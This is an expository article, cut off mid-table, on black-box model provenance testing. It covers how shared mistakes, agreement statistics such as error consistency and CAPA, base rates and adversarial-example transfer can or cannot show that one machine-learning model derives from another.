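# Black-box comparison of machine-learning models: judging from outputs whether two models are related

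## What outputs can reveal about how two models are related

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the program does its task well. Whoever holds the weights can copy the model, alter it or sell access to it. Many owners of commercial models keep the weights on their own servers and let customers send inputs and get outputs through an interface (an API). Black-box model comparison means trying to judge from such outputs alone whether two models are related. Researchers also call it model fingerprinting or provenance testing.

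Suppose a company has trained a classifier that names the plant in a photograph, and a rival later opens a similar service. The company suspects that the rival either obtained its weights or sent its classifier thousands of photographs and trained a new model on the labels that came back. The company can only send photographs to the rival's service and read the answers. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes the same situation for language models, the systems behind chatbots, which produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Company A releases a model under a licence, and Startup B trains it a little further and claims to have built its own from scratch. The startup has a motive to do this because further training takes orders of magnitude less computing than training from scratch.

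In both stories, the accuser's model is the source model and the rival's is the suspect model. If the suspect's makers used the source's weights or outputs, it is a derived model. Otherwise it is an independent model, even if it does the same task or learned from the same data. A tester can err by accusing an independent model or by missing a derived one. Nikolić and colleagues point out that a false accusation may start a lawsuit or make developers retrain a sound model, while a miss may leave a model with a known flaw in use.

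### How one model comes from another

Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*, written for the largest public repository of models, lists four relations between a model and its base. Fine-tuning continues training the base model's weights on new data. An adapter leaves those weights unchanged and adds a small set of new ones. Quantising stores the weights at lower numerical precision, so the model needs fewer computing resources to run. Merging combines the weights of two or more models. Pruning, which deletes some of the weights, belongs in the same group because it also starts from the base model's weights.

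In distillation and model extraction, a developer queries the source model, records its answers and trains another model to reproduce them. The resulting surrogate can have a different architecture and need not share any weights with the source. The process is usually called extraction when the developer has only query access. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) found in *Queries, Representation & Detection* that surrogates are harder to recognise than altered copies, as one would expect.

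Developers usually derive one model from another openly and as a matter of routine. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) mapped 1.86 million models on Hugging Face into family trees. One tree starts from IBM's language model Granite 3.1 and has 146 derivatives over five generations. But uploaders declare the parentage, and about a third of the models have no descriptive page. The record can also be false without anyone lying. In *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026) mention omitted entries, mistaken entries and re-uploads by third parties.

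### What the tester can see

Godinot and colleagues rank levels of access to a classifier from lowest to highest: the label alone, the top few labels, the probability of every label or the raw scores behind the probabilities (logits), and gradients, which show how the output responds to small changes in the input. For a language model, the lowest level is the generated text, and the next is the log-probability of each token, which is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave it.

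In security work, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses "black-box" for an attacker who can query a system but knows little or nothing else about it, "white-box" for one who knows everything about it, and "gray-box" for anything in between. Researchers draw the line between black-box and gray-box differently. Ogawa and colleagues call access to log-probabilities gray-box, while *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) counts output probabilities as part of the black-box setting. Two error rates reported as "black-box" may therefore be based on quite different amounts of information.

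Log-probabilities carry far more information than text, but most services withhold them. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) tested endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 500 models. Of the endpoints they could reach, 23% returned log-probabilities, for between 5 and 20 candidate tokens at each position. *Echoes within the Reasoning* (2026) gives the same maximum of 20 for OpenAI's and DeepSeek's own interfaces. Log-probabilities can also vary between identical requests. When Chauvin and colleagues sent GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" over two weeks, the values fluctuated around an average, because other customers' requests in the same batch and the routing between machines affect the calculation. A test that required exact equality would therefore fail to match a model with itself.

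The tester usually has much more access to the source model than to the suspect, since the accuser tends to own the source. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026), for instance, uses the source's logits to choose its questions but uses only generated text from the suspect.

### Regions, boundaries and adversarial examples

Suppose a classifier takes only two numbers, the length and width of a petal, and answers with one of three species. Each possible input is then a point on a plane. If we colour each point by the model's answer, the plane divides into patches. These patches are the model's decision regions, and the lines between them are its decision boundaries. In symbols, if *h*(*x*) is the model's label for input *x*, the region for label *d* is the set {*x* : *h*(*x*) = *d*}. A photograph has hundreds of thousands of numbers, so we can't draw its regions, but the same definitions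 apply.

Suppose two teams train such a classifier independently. Most real flowers fall well inside a patch, and training forces both models to colour those places correctly. Between species, where there are few flowers, the data hardly constrain the line, so chance factors in training, such as the random starting weights, help determine where it runs. A fine-tuned copy starts with the source's lines and shifts them somewhat. Most tests on classifiers rely on this difference. Zhang and colleagues write that derived models often inherit the fine structure of the regions, and that independent models are less likely to reproduce it.

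Agreement on easy inputs is weak evidence that two models are related. The useful inputs are those near a decision boundary or in an unusual region where the source model gives a wrong answer.

An adversarial example is one way to find such a place. If a flower's point lies just inside its patch, a short push can move it across the line. The move is tiny on the sheet, and a person may not notice a similar change to a photograph, but the label changes. An attacker with white-box access can compute the direction of the push from the gradient, a method that NIST traces to two independent discoveries in 2013. If a second model has its boundary in nearly the same place, it mislabels the altered input too, and the example is said to transfer. Examples also transfer between independent models, partly because these models learn similar features from similar data, so one shared adversarial example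 is very weak evidence that two models are related.

Open-ended text has no fixed set of labels, so it has no ready-made regions. Testers therefore treat the next token as the label, or ask multiple-choice questions and use the options as labels.

### The form of a test

Godinot and colleagues break existing tests into choosing queries, representing the answers and deciding. With the decision spelled out, a test runs as follows.

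1. The tester chooses a set of inputs and records the source's answers. Inputs and answers together form the fingerprint.
2. The tester sends the same inputs to the suspect.
3. The tester turns the two sets of answers into a score. The simplest is the matching rate, the share of inputs on which the answers agree: (1/*T*) Σ **1**[*f*(*x*ⱼ) = *g*(*x*ⱼ)], where *f* is the source, *g* the suspect, *T* the number of inputs, and **1**[·] equals 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.
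4. The tester compares the score with scores from reference models, which are known to be independent, and flags the suspect if its score is clearly higher.

The fourth step is the one that turns a similarity into evidence. Say the rival's plant classifier matches the source on 70 of 100 inputs. If five reference models match on 30 to 40, the result is striking; if they match on 65 to 72, it is worthless. Nikolić and colleagues argue that no fixed threshold could do this job, because the similarity left after fine-tuning depends on how heavy the fine-tuning was and how far the new task lies from the old. They call their reference models controls, and they require the suspect to be significantly closer to the source than to every one of the controls. (Statistics that subtract the agreement expected by chance do part of the same work.)

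The result then depends on the choice of reference models. If they differ from the source model in task or training data more than an honest competitor's model would, they agree with the source too rarely. This sets the threshold for relatedness too low, and the test wrongly flags the competitor's model as related.

The suspect model's owner can also interfere with the comparison. Godinot and colleagues list compressing incoming images, adding noise to the outputs and returning only the top labels. Both Nikolić and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues assume that the owner does none of this to evade their tests, so their miss rates don't account for deliberate evasion.

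Fingerprinting in this sense uses traits that a model already has, so an owner can start after the model is released. Watermarking requires planting a mark in advance, such as a fixed reply to a secret input. The term's meaning has shifted, and *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) uses "fingerprinting" for both methods, calling natural fingerprints intrinsic and planted ones invasive.

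### Three questions that are easily confused

Outputs can show whether two models behave alike, which Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) call functional similarity in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*. It can be measured for any two models with the same task, but it has no necessary connection with ancestry. For example, two classifiers that are each right on 95% of inputs must agree on at least 90% of them, whoever built them. Klabunde and colleagues also warn that a high similarity score on one set of inputs may only mean that the inputs were easy.

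*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) defines two services as running the same model if they produce outputs with exactly the same probabilities for a given set of prompts. Under this definition, a quantised or fine-tuned copy counts as a different model. The paper's test could usually distinguish Llama-3 8B, an open model from Meta, from a version fine-tuned for only 42 steps. Because the test also separates closely related models, detecting a difference does not show that two models are independent. The size of the difference is not a reliable guide to ancestry either. Gao and colleagues found that the outputs of some commercial versions of Llama models were further from those of Meta's published weights than the outputs of an entirely different model would have been.

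An accuser asks whether one model derives from the other, which is a question about the models' history. Outputs are only indirect evidence of derivation, because the inference relies on the claim that so much similarity of this kind would be very unlikely without it.

Even when two models are correctly judged to be related, their matching rate cannot show which came first, as Ogawa and colleagues stress, because the rate of *f* with *g* equals that of *g* with *f*. Two fine-tuned versions of one public model may also match closely even though neither descends from the other. *Witness Overlap* (2026) therefore treats finding a family of models and ordering its members as separate stages.

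Ogawa and colleagues use log-probabilities to infer which model descends from which. Fine-tuning raises the probability that a model gives to its training examples, and the model's descendants inherit the rise. In family trees they built themselves, their method picked the right parent for 74% of models when they had the actual training examples, compared with about 17% for guessing in a tree of seven. The method also needs a list of the fine-tuning tasks and assumes that no member of the family is missing, conditions that are hard to meet in a dispute between unconnected parties.

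### How often a test is wrong

A test's true-positive rate is the share of derived models it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of independent models it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both, so neither means much without the other. Godinot and colleagues report the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 5%, while Zhang and colleagues report it at a false-positive rate of 1%.

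AUC summarizes a test's performance over all thresholds. It is the probability that a randomly chosen derived model scores higher than a randomly chosen independent one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Suppose three derived models score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, and two independent ones score 0.6 and 0.3. The derived model scores higher in five of the six pairings, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. AUC is useful for ranking methods, but an accuser uses one strict threshold, and a test with a high AUC can still do poorly there.

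Neither error rate gives the probability that an accusation is right. That also depends on the base rate, the share of suspects that really are derived. Take a test that flags 90% of derived models and 1% of independent ones, and apply it to 10,000 suspects of which one in a hundred is derived. It flags 90 of the 100 derived models and 99 of the 9,900 independent ones. Of 189 accusations 90 are right, or about 48%. In general, with base rate *b*, the share of right accusations (the precision) is

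TPR × *b* / (TPR × *b* + FPR × (1 − *b*)).

Catching every derived model would lift the 48% only to 50%. Cutting false positives helps far more, as the figures for a true-positive rate of 90% show:

| Share of suspects that are derived | Precision at 5% false positives | at 1% | at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 15% | 48% | 90% |
| 1 in 10 | 67% | 91% | 99% |
| 1 in 2 | 95% | 99% | 99.9% |

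The bottom row resembles a dispute in which the accuser already has other grounds for suspicion, and the top row resembles a search through many models. A search can give much worse results than the top row shows. Running the same test for IBM's Granite model over all 1.86 million models that Laufer and colleagues counted would flag about 131 of the 146 declared derivatives, along with some 18,600 other models. Precision figures from benchmarks also depend on the mix of pairs tested, so the 90 to 95% that Nikolić and colleagues report applies to the mix of derived and independent pairs in their benchmarks.

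The false-positive rate is hard to establish. Godinot and colleagues note that fingerprinting, unlike watermarking, has no theoretical guarantee on false alarms, so testers have to estimate the rate from experiments on independent models. A tester who sees no false alarms among 100 such models can rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 3%. The kind of independent model matters as much as the number. Benchmarks may use models trained on different data as their unrelated examples, while the rival model in a real dispute has often been trained for the same task on much the same data. Nikolić and colleagues name such shared training data as a possible source of false positives in their own test.

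## Agreement beyond chance: shared mistakes among language models

The simplest way to compare two language models is to give both the same multiple-choice test and count how often they choose the same option. This raw agreement rises with accuracy, whether or not the models are related. If two models get questions right independently of each other, both are right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the questions when each is 90% accurate, but on only 25% when each is 50% accurate.

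Researchers deal with this either by subtracting the agreement that accuracy alone would produce or by looking only at questions that both models got wrong. Both methods give more weight to mistakes, which seem to be better evidence that two models are related because a question has one right answer and usually several wrong ones. But language models from different companies also make many of the same mistakes.

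### Error consistency

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed a correction called error consistency, originally to find out whether image classifiers and people stumble over the same pictures. It uses only whether each answer is right or wrong. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the two accuracies, and let *c*_obs be the share of items on which both models are right or both are wrong. If the errors were independent, the expected share would be

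*c*_exp = *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂),

where the first term is the chance that both are right and the second the chance that both are wrong. Error consistency is then

κ = (*c*_obs − *c*_exp) / (1 − *c*_exp).

The numerator is the agreement beyond chance, and the denominator is the largest possible agreement beyond chance. The same fraction appears in Cohen's kappa, a 1960 statistic that measures how far two people agree when they sort the same cases into categories. A κ of 1 means the two models always fail on the same items, and a κ of 0 means their failures overlap no more than those of independent models would.

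Two models that are each 90% accurate would match in being right or wrong on 0.81 + 0.01 = 82% of items by chance. If they actually match on 94%, κ is (0.94 − 0.82) / 0.18, or 0.67. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, interpret κ for equally accurate models as the share of outcomes that the second model would have to copy from the first if it settled the rest at random. Copying two thirds and leaving one third to chance gives 0.67 + 0.33 × 0.82, which is the observed 94%. The copying only illustrates the arithmetic, and a κ of 0.67 doesn't mean that any copying took place.

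In the original experiments, Geirhos and colleagues compared sixteen standard image classifiers, all trained on the same large photograph collection, ImageNet. On 160 line drawings, the pair with the highest κ (0.793) was DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18, which come from different design families and have 121 and 18 layers. Pairs from the same family scored higher on average, but nearly all pairs scored high. Pairs of people averaged 0.33 on another set of altered images. Anyone who treated 0.67 as proof of derivation would have wrongly accused an independent model here. The shared training data are an obvious explanation, but all sixteen models are also convolutional networks, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the data from that of the general design.

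Error consistency can also miss a derived model. Suppose the source model is right on 90% of items and a surrogate distilled from it is right on only 70%. The two can match on at most 80% of items, which happens when the surrogate fails on every item the source fails on. They would match on 66% by chance, so κ cannot exceed 0.14 / 0.34 = 0.41, about half of what the two unrelated image classifiers reached. If one model makes no mistakes and the other makes some, κ is 0 whether or not they are related.

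The estimate is also noisy: in simulations by Klein and colleagues, the 95% confidence interval for κ was still about 0.2 wide with 400 items. They recommend at least 1,000 items and a test hard enough to keep accuracy around 75%, and no higher than 90%. A tester comparing two strong models would have to avoid the easier public benchmarks, because such models make few errors on them.

### Telling different mistakes apart

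Under error consistency, two models that both miss a question count as agreeing even if one chose B and the other D. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) set out to fix this because they wanted to know how far one language model can be trusted to check another. They also wanted to use the probabilities a model gives to the options, since two models can choose different answers but barely differ (splitting a two-option question 49–51 and 51–49), or choose the same answer with very different confidence (giving the first option 99% and 51%).

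Their measure, CAPA (chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement), keeps the shape of κ and redefines both of its ingredients:

κₚ = (*c*ᵖ_obs − *c*ᵖ_exp) / (1 − *c*ᵖ_exp)

*c*ᵖ_obs = (1/|*D*|) Σₓ Σᵢ *p*₁(*o*ᵢ) · *p*₂(*o*ᵢ)

*c*ᵖ_exp = *p̄*₁*p̄*₂ + (1 − *p̄*₁)(1 − *p̄*₂) · (1/|*D*|) Σₓ 1/(|*O*(*x*)| − 1)

Here *D* is the set of questions, *O*(*x*) is the set of options for question *x*, and *p*₁(*o*ᵢ) is the probability the first model gives option *i*. The observed agreement is the chance that the two models would pick the same option if each drew its answer at random according to its own probabilities. If one model gives three options 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the other gives them 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, that chance is 0.30 + 0.12 + 0.01 = 0.43.

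In the chance term, *p̄*₁ and *p̄*₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option. The first product covers agreement on the right answer. The second covers agreement on a wrong answer, and its last factor accounts for the possibility that the models choose different wrong options. With four options, three are wrong, so independent models would choose the same one a third of the time when both are wrong. For two models with *p̄* = 0.5, chance agreement is therefore 0.25 + 0.25/3 = 0.33, whereas under error consistency it would be 0.50.

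An exact copy of a model doesn't score 1 on CAPA unless the model puts all its probability on one option every time. CAPA counts the model with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 as agreeing with itself only 46% of the time. A tester using CAPA to judge ancestry should therefore compare the suspect's score with the score the source gets when compared with itself. If the suspect's interface doesn't return probabilities, the tester can assign 1 to the chosen option and 0 to the rest. A copy that always repeats the source's choices then scores 1, and on two-option questions the measure reduces to error consistency.

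Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to 130 models from a public Hugging Face leaderboard. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with others in its group that came from different developers, so that distillation or further training within one company would not distort the result. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, and the trend was stronger among instruction-tuned models, which are further trained to follow requests. The trend appeared even though the comparison excluded the most likely relatives, but some of the remaining pairs could still be related, since one company can train on another's outputs.

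### How often models share a wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured shared mistakes more directly and on a larger scale. For each pair of models, they calculated how often the two chose the same wrong option on questions both got wrong. They did this for 349 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard and 71 from HELM, a benchmark collection run at Stanford. In a third dataset, 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions on a scale from 1 to 10. These ratings have no wrong options, so the researchers subtracted a human rating from each model's rating and correlated the differences.

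| | Hugging Face | HELM | Résumés |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 | 20 |
| Items per model | 12,032 | 14,042 | 1,800 |
| Mean agreement when both are wrong | 0.42 | 0.60 | – |
| Agreement if wrong options were picked at random | 0.13 | 0.33 | – |
| Added by a shared developer | 0.066 | 0.022 | 0.021 (not significant) |
| Added by a shared architecture | 0.076 | – | – |
| Variation explained by the regression | 34% | 61% | 42% |

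The random baselines differ because HELM's questions have three wrong options and most of the Hugging Face questions have nine. Every pair in the Hugging Face data exceeded its baseline, as did 97.5% of the pairs on HELM. A test for derivation that flagged any pair sharing more mistakes than random guessing would produce would therefore flag nearly every pair. Models that really are related probably inflate the Hugging Face average somewhat, because the leaderboard hosts many fine-tuned versions of the same public models. But the excess over chance is just as clear on HELM, which concentrates on the larger companies' models.

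The last three rows of the table come from regressions that predict a pair's agreement from its characteristics. A shared developer or architecture raises agreement, as one would expect if derived models inherit mistakes, but only by a few percentage points. (Two models can have the same architecture without sharing any weights.) Accuracy matters more on HELM. When both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average, the share of wrong answers they have in common rises by 0.136. The regression therefore predicts agreement of about 0.74 for two such models from rival companies and about 0.62 for two average models from the same company, so a tester who ranked pairs by agreement alone would tend to rank the more accurate rivals higher. On the Hugging Face data, the same increase in accuracy adds only 0.05, less than a shared developer does.

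Part of the accuracy effect may come from selection. Strong models get the ordinary questions right, so the questions that two strong models both miss are more likely to be unusually hard, be badly written or have a very tempting wrong option. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure ignores differences in question difficulty and in how close a wrong option is to the right one. In a preliminary analysis, Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions, which suggests that difficulty isn't the main cause.

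Some closely related models do stand out. On HELM, Meta's Llama 3.2 90B, which handles images as well as text, chose the same wrong option as Llama 3.1 70B on 97% of the questions that both missed. That is far above the average of 60% for all pairs and the 74% predicted for strong rivals. Kim and colleagues note that it fits the known history, since Meta built the 90B model on a related text-only model. Derived and independent models could both fall in the wide range between these ordinary rates and 97%, and none of these datasets establishes how many of each do.

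### Why unrelated models choose the same wrong option

Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, tried to recover the families of 37 models from shared mistakes alone. He used the models' recorded answers to MMLU-Pro, a hard test of more than 12,000 questions. For each pair, he counted the matching wrong answers on questions that both models missed, then calculated a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which that count exceeded the count expected from random choice. The lowest z-score of any pair was 2.97 and the median was 13.15.

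These z-scores measure how certain it is that agreement exceeds chance, and with enough questions even a small excess becomes certain. For the median pair, there were about 4,600 questions that both models got wrong. With that many ten-option questions, agreement of 17% where chance predicts 11% would give a z-score of 13. A modest similarity can therefore produce a huge z-score, which in a dispute would make the models seem more alike than they are.

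When Bradley grouped the models by these scores, the result looked partly like a family tree. Anthropic's models formed one cluster and Meta's Llama models another, within a broader split between proprietary and open models. But Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which Meta made by further training Llama-3-70B, stood apart from every other model, including its own base. A test based on these scores would have missed this publicly known relationship. The shape of the tree also depended on the clustering method, and Bradley advises reading it qualitatively.

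He found that all 37 models missed 160 of the questions. On one of these, all 37 chose the same option, and on six more, 36 of them did. In six of these seven cases, the test was at fault because either the official answer was wrong or more than one option was correct. The models had agreed because their answer was right, or at least defensible. Such questions are rare, but they would look the most incriminating in a list of shared errors, so an accuser should check the answer key before using any of them.

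Sound questions can also lead models to the same mistake. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested models on legal questions and found that those that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, often because that option was attractive. Sometimes the wording of the options is enough to make one attractive. Bradley asked GPT-4o nine questions 1,200 times each, then repeated the test with only the three candidate answers shown. The model still strongly favoured particular answers, and in at least one case it most often chose the same wrong answer as before.

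The order of the answer options can matter too. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) found that the largest pattern in the errors of 24 models, beyond overall skill, was a preference for certain answer letters. When he rotated the options, the models still preferred the same letters. Most of this preference came from a single small model, Llama-3.2-1B. After Ali removed the effect of letters on guesses, only a marginal excess was left, which he traced partly to two pairs of near-duplicate models. He took that last step after seeing the results, so it is suggestive at best. Rotating the options is still a simple precaution when comparing two models' mistakes.

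The baseline can also account for some wrong options being more popular than others. The chance terms in CAPA and in the work of Bradley and of Kim and colleagues all assume that a model that errs is equally likely to choose any wrong option. If models tend to choose the same wrong option, all three will show excess agreement even between unrelated models. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, replaced this assumption with data. They ran each of 38 recent models five times on ten benchmarks. For each pair, they used the other 36 models to estimate how often two wrong answers to a given question coincide. They then compared the pair's shared errors with what they would expect from that rate and the two models' own error rates.

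Shared failure stayed above the new baseline. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, the average excess was about 0.14, whether the two models' ordinary written answers were close in meaning or far apart. The excess did vary with how much text structure the answers shared. To measure this, Tieman and Markou calculated how much space a compression program could save by storing two models' answers together, correcting for how often each character occurs. The average excess was 0.167 for the pairs with the most structure in common and 0.086 for those with the least.

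The remaining excess is hard to interpret because the baseline, though it allows for tempting options, still assumes that two models' errors fall on unrelated questions. Questions that are hard for every model therefore still raise the figure. Tieman and Markou say that their measure mixes failing on the same questions with choosing the same wrong answer, and that separating the two would show which one the link with writing reflects.

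### Forecasts and numerical estimates

Models also share errors when they estimate probabilities instead of choosing among options. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of "yes" on 568 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. He calculated each error as the forecast minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The correlations between pairs of models' errors were 0.82, 0.75 and 0.74, with an average of 0.77. Because some models might have learned outcomes from their training data, Spiro also removed the questions on which all three were correct and extremely confident. The average correlation on the remaining 414 was 0.78.

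He concludes that the three act almost as a single forecaster with some noise, and contrasts the figure with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 reported for members of human crowds. But much of the 0.77 may come from the calculation. Each error is a forecast minus the same outcome, so the errors move together even if the forecasts are unrelated. Suppose two forecasters know nothing and always answer close to 50%, each with independent random variation of about ten percentage points. If half the events happen, their errors correlate at 0.25 / 0.26 = 0.96. The study needs a baseline for unrelated forecasters on the same questions before its correlations can count as evidence that the models share anything. The same objection applies to the résumé ratings of Kim and colleagues, because both remainders are calculated by subtracting the same human score.

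Spiro suggests that the real similarity may come from overlapping training text, similar methods of training on human feedback and the common transformer architecture. None of these requires one company to have used another's model. He also compared the models' average bias in five subject areas with that of human forecasters before ChatGPT appeared, and found a correlation of 0.87. Five data points are very few, but the result is consistent with the models having learned the same human habits from the same writing.

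*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examines rough estimates of unknown quantities made by 15 small models. When two answers to the same question came from the same model, their errors correlated at 0.91, compared with 0.59 when they came from different models. But pairs of models from the same family were not distinguishably more alike than pairs from different families. At least on this task, errors gave some evidence of which model produced an answer but no usable evidence of which models were related, which someone looking for altered copies would need.

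### When overlap can support an accusation

A high overlap in mistakes can come from derivation, common training data, faulty answer keys or simply both models being accurate, and the cause can't be determined from the overlap alone. Reference models therefore have to match the suspect in accuracy as well as in training data. The 36 other models in Tieman and Markou's baseline partly control for these other causes. Next-token agreement and fingerprints built from a source model's mistakes are ambiguous in the same way.

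Kim and colleagues found that two models on HELM, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3, chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of the questions that both missed. Those questions made up about 22% of the test, or roughly 3,100, so the two models differed on about four of them. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relation between the two. The agreement is higher than that of the two Llama models, whose connection is public, and far above anything that accuracy or tempting options produced elsewhere in the data, so coincidence is not a serious explanation. But the figure cannot show whether one model derived from the other, both came from a common ancestor under some private arrangement, or someone recorded one model's answers under both names.

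## Adversarial transfer between image classifiers

Shared mistakes on ordinary test questions are ambiguous evidence that two models are related, partly because nobody wrote the questions to target a particular model. An adversarial example is designed to fool one model, but it often transfers to independent models too, and a short calculation shows why.

### Why an example can fool a second model

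The simplest classifier has two labels and a flat decision boundary. It multiplies each number in the input *x* by a weight, adds the results and a constant *b*, and chooses a label by the sign of the total, *w*·*x* + *b*. The distance from *x* to the boundary is the absolute value of that total divided by the length of the weight vector *w*. Because *w* is perpendicular to the boundary, the shortest path from *x* to the boundary is parallel to *w*.

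Let A and B be two such classifiers, both of which label *x* correctly as positive, at distances *d*_A and *d*_B from their boundaries. An attacker who knows only A takes a step of length ε against A's weight vector:

*x*′ = *x* − ε *w*_A / ‖*w*_A‖

A's distance falls by ε. B's distance becomes

*d*_B − ε (*w*_A·*w*_B) / (‖*w*_A‖ ‖*w*_B‖) = *d*_B − ε cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the two weight vectors. The step fools A if ε is greater than *d*_A, and it fools B if ε cos θ is greater than *d*_B. If both distances are 1 and cos θ is 0.5, a step of 1.5 fools only A, and it takes a step longer than 2 to fool B as well. If the vectors are at right angles, no step against A ever fools B.

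In a photograph made of 150,000 numbers, two directions picked at random are almost at right angles, with a cosine of about 0.002, positive or negative. If the direction that fools model A were unrelated to model B, an alteration in that direction would have to be at least some 500 times as long as the smallest one that fools B. Transfer with small alterations therefore shows that the two models have something in common, but this may come from similar training data.

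Neural networks have curved boundaries, so an attacker uses the gradient of the loss (the error that training minimises) in place of *w*. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) approximates the loss by a straight line and reaches much the same account. Transfer depends on the angle between the two models' gradients and on the size of the second model's gradient. It also depends on how irregular the first model's loss is, because an attacker can get stuck on a bump that only that model has.

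The approximation can fail when the boundaries are curved. *TRS* (2021), a study of groups of models that resist transfer, points out that two such boundaries can run very close together even if the models' gradients are perpendicular almost everywhere. It proves that perpendicular gradients guarantee low transfer only if both models are also smooth, meaning that their gradients change slowly as the input changes.

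Transfer doesn't require the two models to work alike inside. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) compared 18-layer networks trained to classify the small photographs in CIFAR-10. Images altered to fool one network could fool others, but alterations to a network's internal representation of an image transferred little or not at all.

### How close the boundaries lie

The explanation in terms of decision boundaries goes back to Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*. They trained a logistic regression, a support vector machine (two older kinds of classifier) and a neural network on handwritten digits, and did the same for Android apps that were either harmless or malicious. Starting from each test input, they moved in three directions:

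- the legitimate direction, towards the nearest test input of a different class;
- the adversarial direction, towards an adversarial example made for the first model;
- a random direction, towards a random input that the first model labels differently.

In each direction, the measured distance *D*(*f*, *x*) is how far the input *x* must move before model *f* changes its label. The gap between two models' boundaries in that direction is |*D*(*f*₁, *x*) − *D*(*f*₂, *x*)|. An adversarial example that goes past the first model's boundary by more than this gap will usually cross the second model's boundary too.

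The boundary was closest in the adversarial direction and farthest away in the random direction. For most pairs of models and all three directions, the gap was smaller than the distance to the first boundary. On the digits, for example, the logistic regression's boundary was about 4 units away in the legitimate direction, and the other models' boundaries were within 1 unit of it. The adversarial steps were 5 units long, which left plenty of room to cross both. (The gaps in the adversarial direction were much larger when the support vector machine was the first model, probably because of how Tramèr and colleagues had implemented it.)

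These models were all independent and of different kinds, so their closeness must come largely from the data and the task. Another of their experiments shows this more directly, because it altered the images without using any model. They calculated the difference between the average 3 and the average 7, then shifted every image of a 3 or 7 by 4 units along that difference towards the other digit. A person could still read the digits easily. A linear model's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 39%, an ordinary neural network's from 99.3% to 43%, and a convolutional network's from 99.9% to 76%. If two companies' models both failed on these images, the shared failure would reflect how 3s and 7s differ and would not be evidence of copying.

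Shared training data don't guarantee transfer, though. Tramèr and colleagues also trained a linear and a quadratic model on the 3s and 7s, and found that more than 60% of adversarial examples transferred between them. They then gave two central pixels opposite signs in every 3 and matching signs in every 7. A quadratic model can classify the images from this pattern alone, but a linear model can't use it. After retraining on the altered images, both models were still easy to fool, but adversarial examples made for one didn't work on the other. The researchers left open whether any real dataset behaves like this.

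### A similarity score built from transfer

In *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability*, Hwang, Han and colleagues (2022) used the transfer of adversarial attacks to define a similarity score called SAT. They wanted to find out which design choices make classifiers differ, rather than to detect copies. They calculate the score for models A and B as follows.

1. Keep only the images that both models classify correctly, so that ordinary mistakes don't count as transfer. Call this set *X*.
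2. For each image *x* with true label *y*, make one adversarial example against A, *x*_A, and another against B, *x*_B. The attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes 50 small steps along the gradient and never changes a colour value by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.
3. Show A's examples to B and B's examples to A, and count the errors.
4. Average the two error rates, as percentages, and take the natural logarithm:

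SAT(A, B) = log max{ε_s, 100 × (1 / 2|*X*|) Σₓ (**1**[A(*x*_B) ≠ *y*] + **1**[B(*x*_A) ≠ *y*])}

The small constant ε_s only avoids taking the logarithm of zero. Suppose both models classify 1,000 images correctly, adversarial examples made against A fool B on 300 of them, and those made against B fool A on 100. The models then make 400 errors in 2,000 trials, or 20%, so the score is log 20 = 3.0. A model compared with itself gets the maximum score, log 100, or about 4.6, if the attack always works.

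Hwang and colleagues applied the score to 69 classifiers from a public library, using 5,000 ImageNet images. To exclude other influences, they chose models with accuracies between 79% and 83% that were trained without extra data or distillation. They tried to predict the scores from 13 features of the models' designs. The basic type, such as convolutional network or transformer, mattered most, but the design of the first layers was also important. They then sorted the models into ten clusters by score. One cluster consisted mostly of ResNets and close variants, and another mostly of transformers that cut the image into patches of 16 × 16 pixels.

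They also trained or collected many versions of two popular designs, the convolutional network ResNet-50 and the transformer ViT-S. The percentages in this table are the average scores, converted back from logarithms.

| What differs between the two models | ResNet-50 | ViT-S |
|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights | 4.23 (69%) | 4.21 (67%) |
| Settings such as the learning rate | 4.05 (57%) | 4.22 (68%) |
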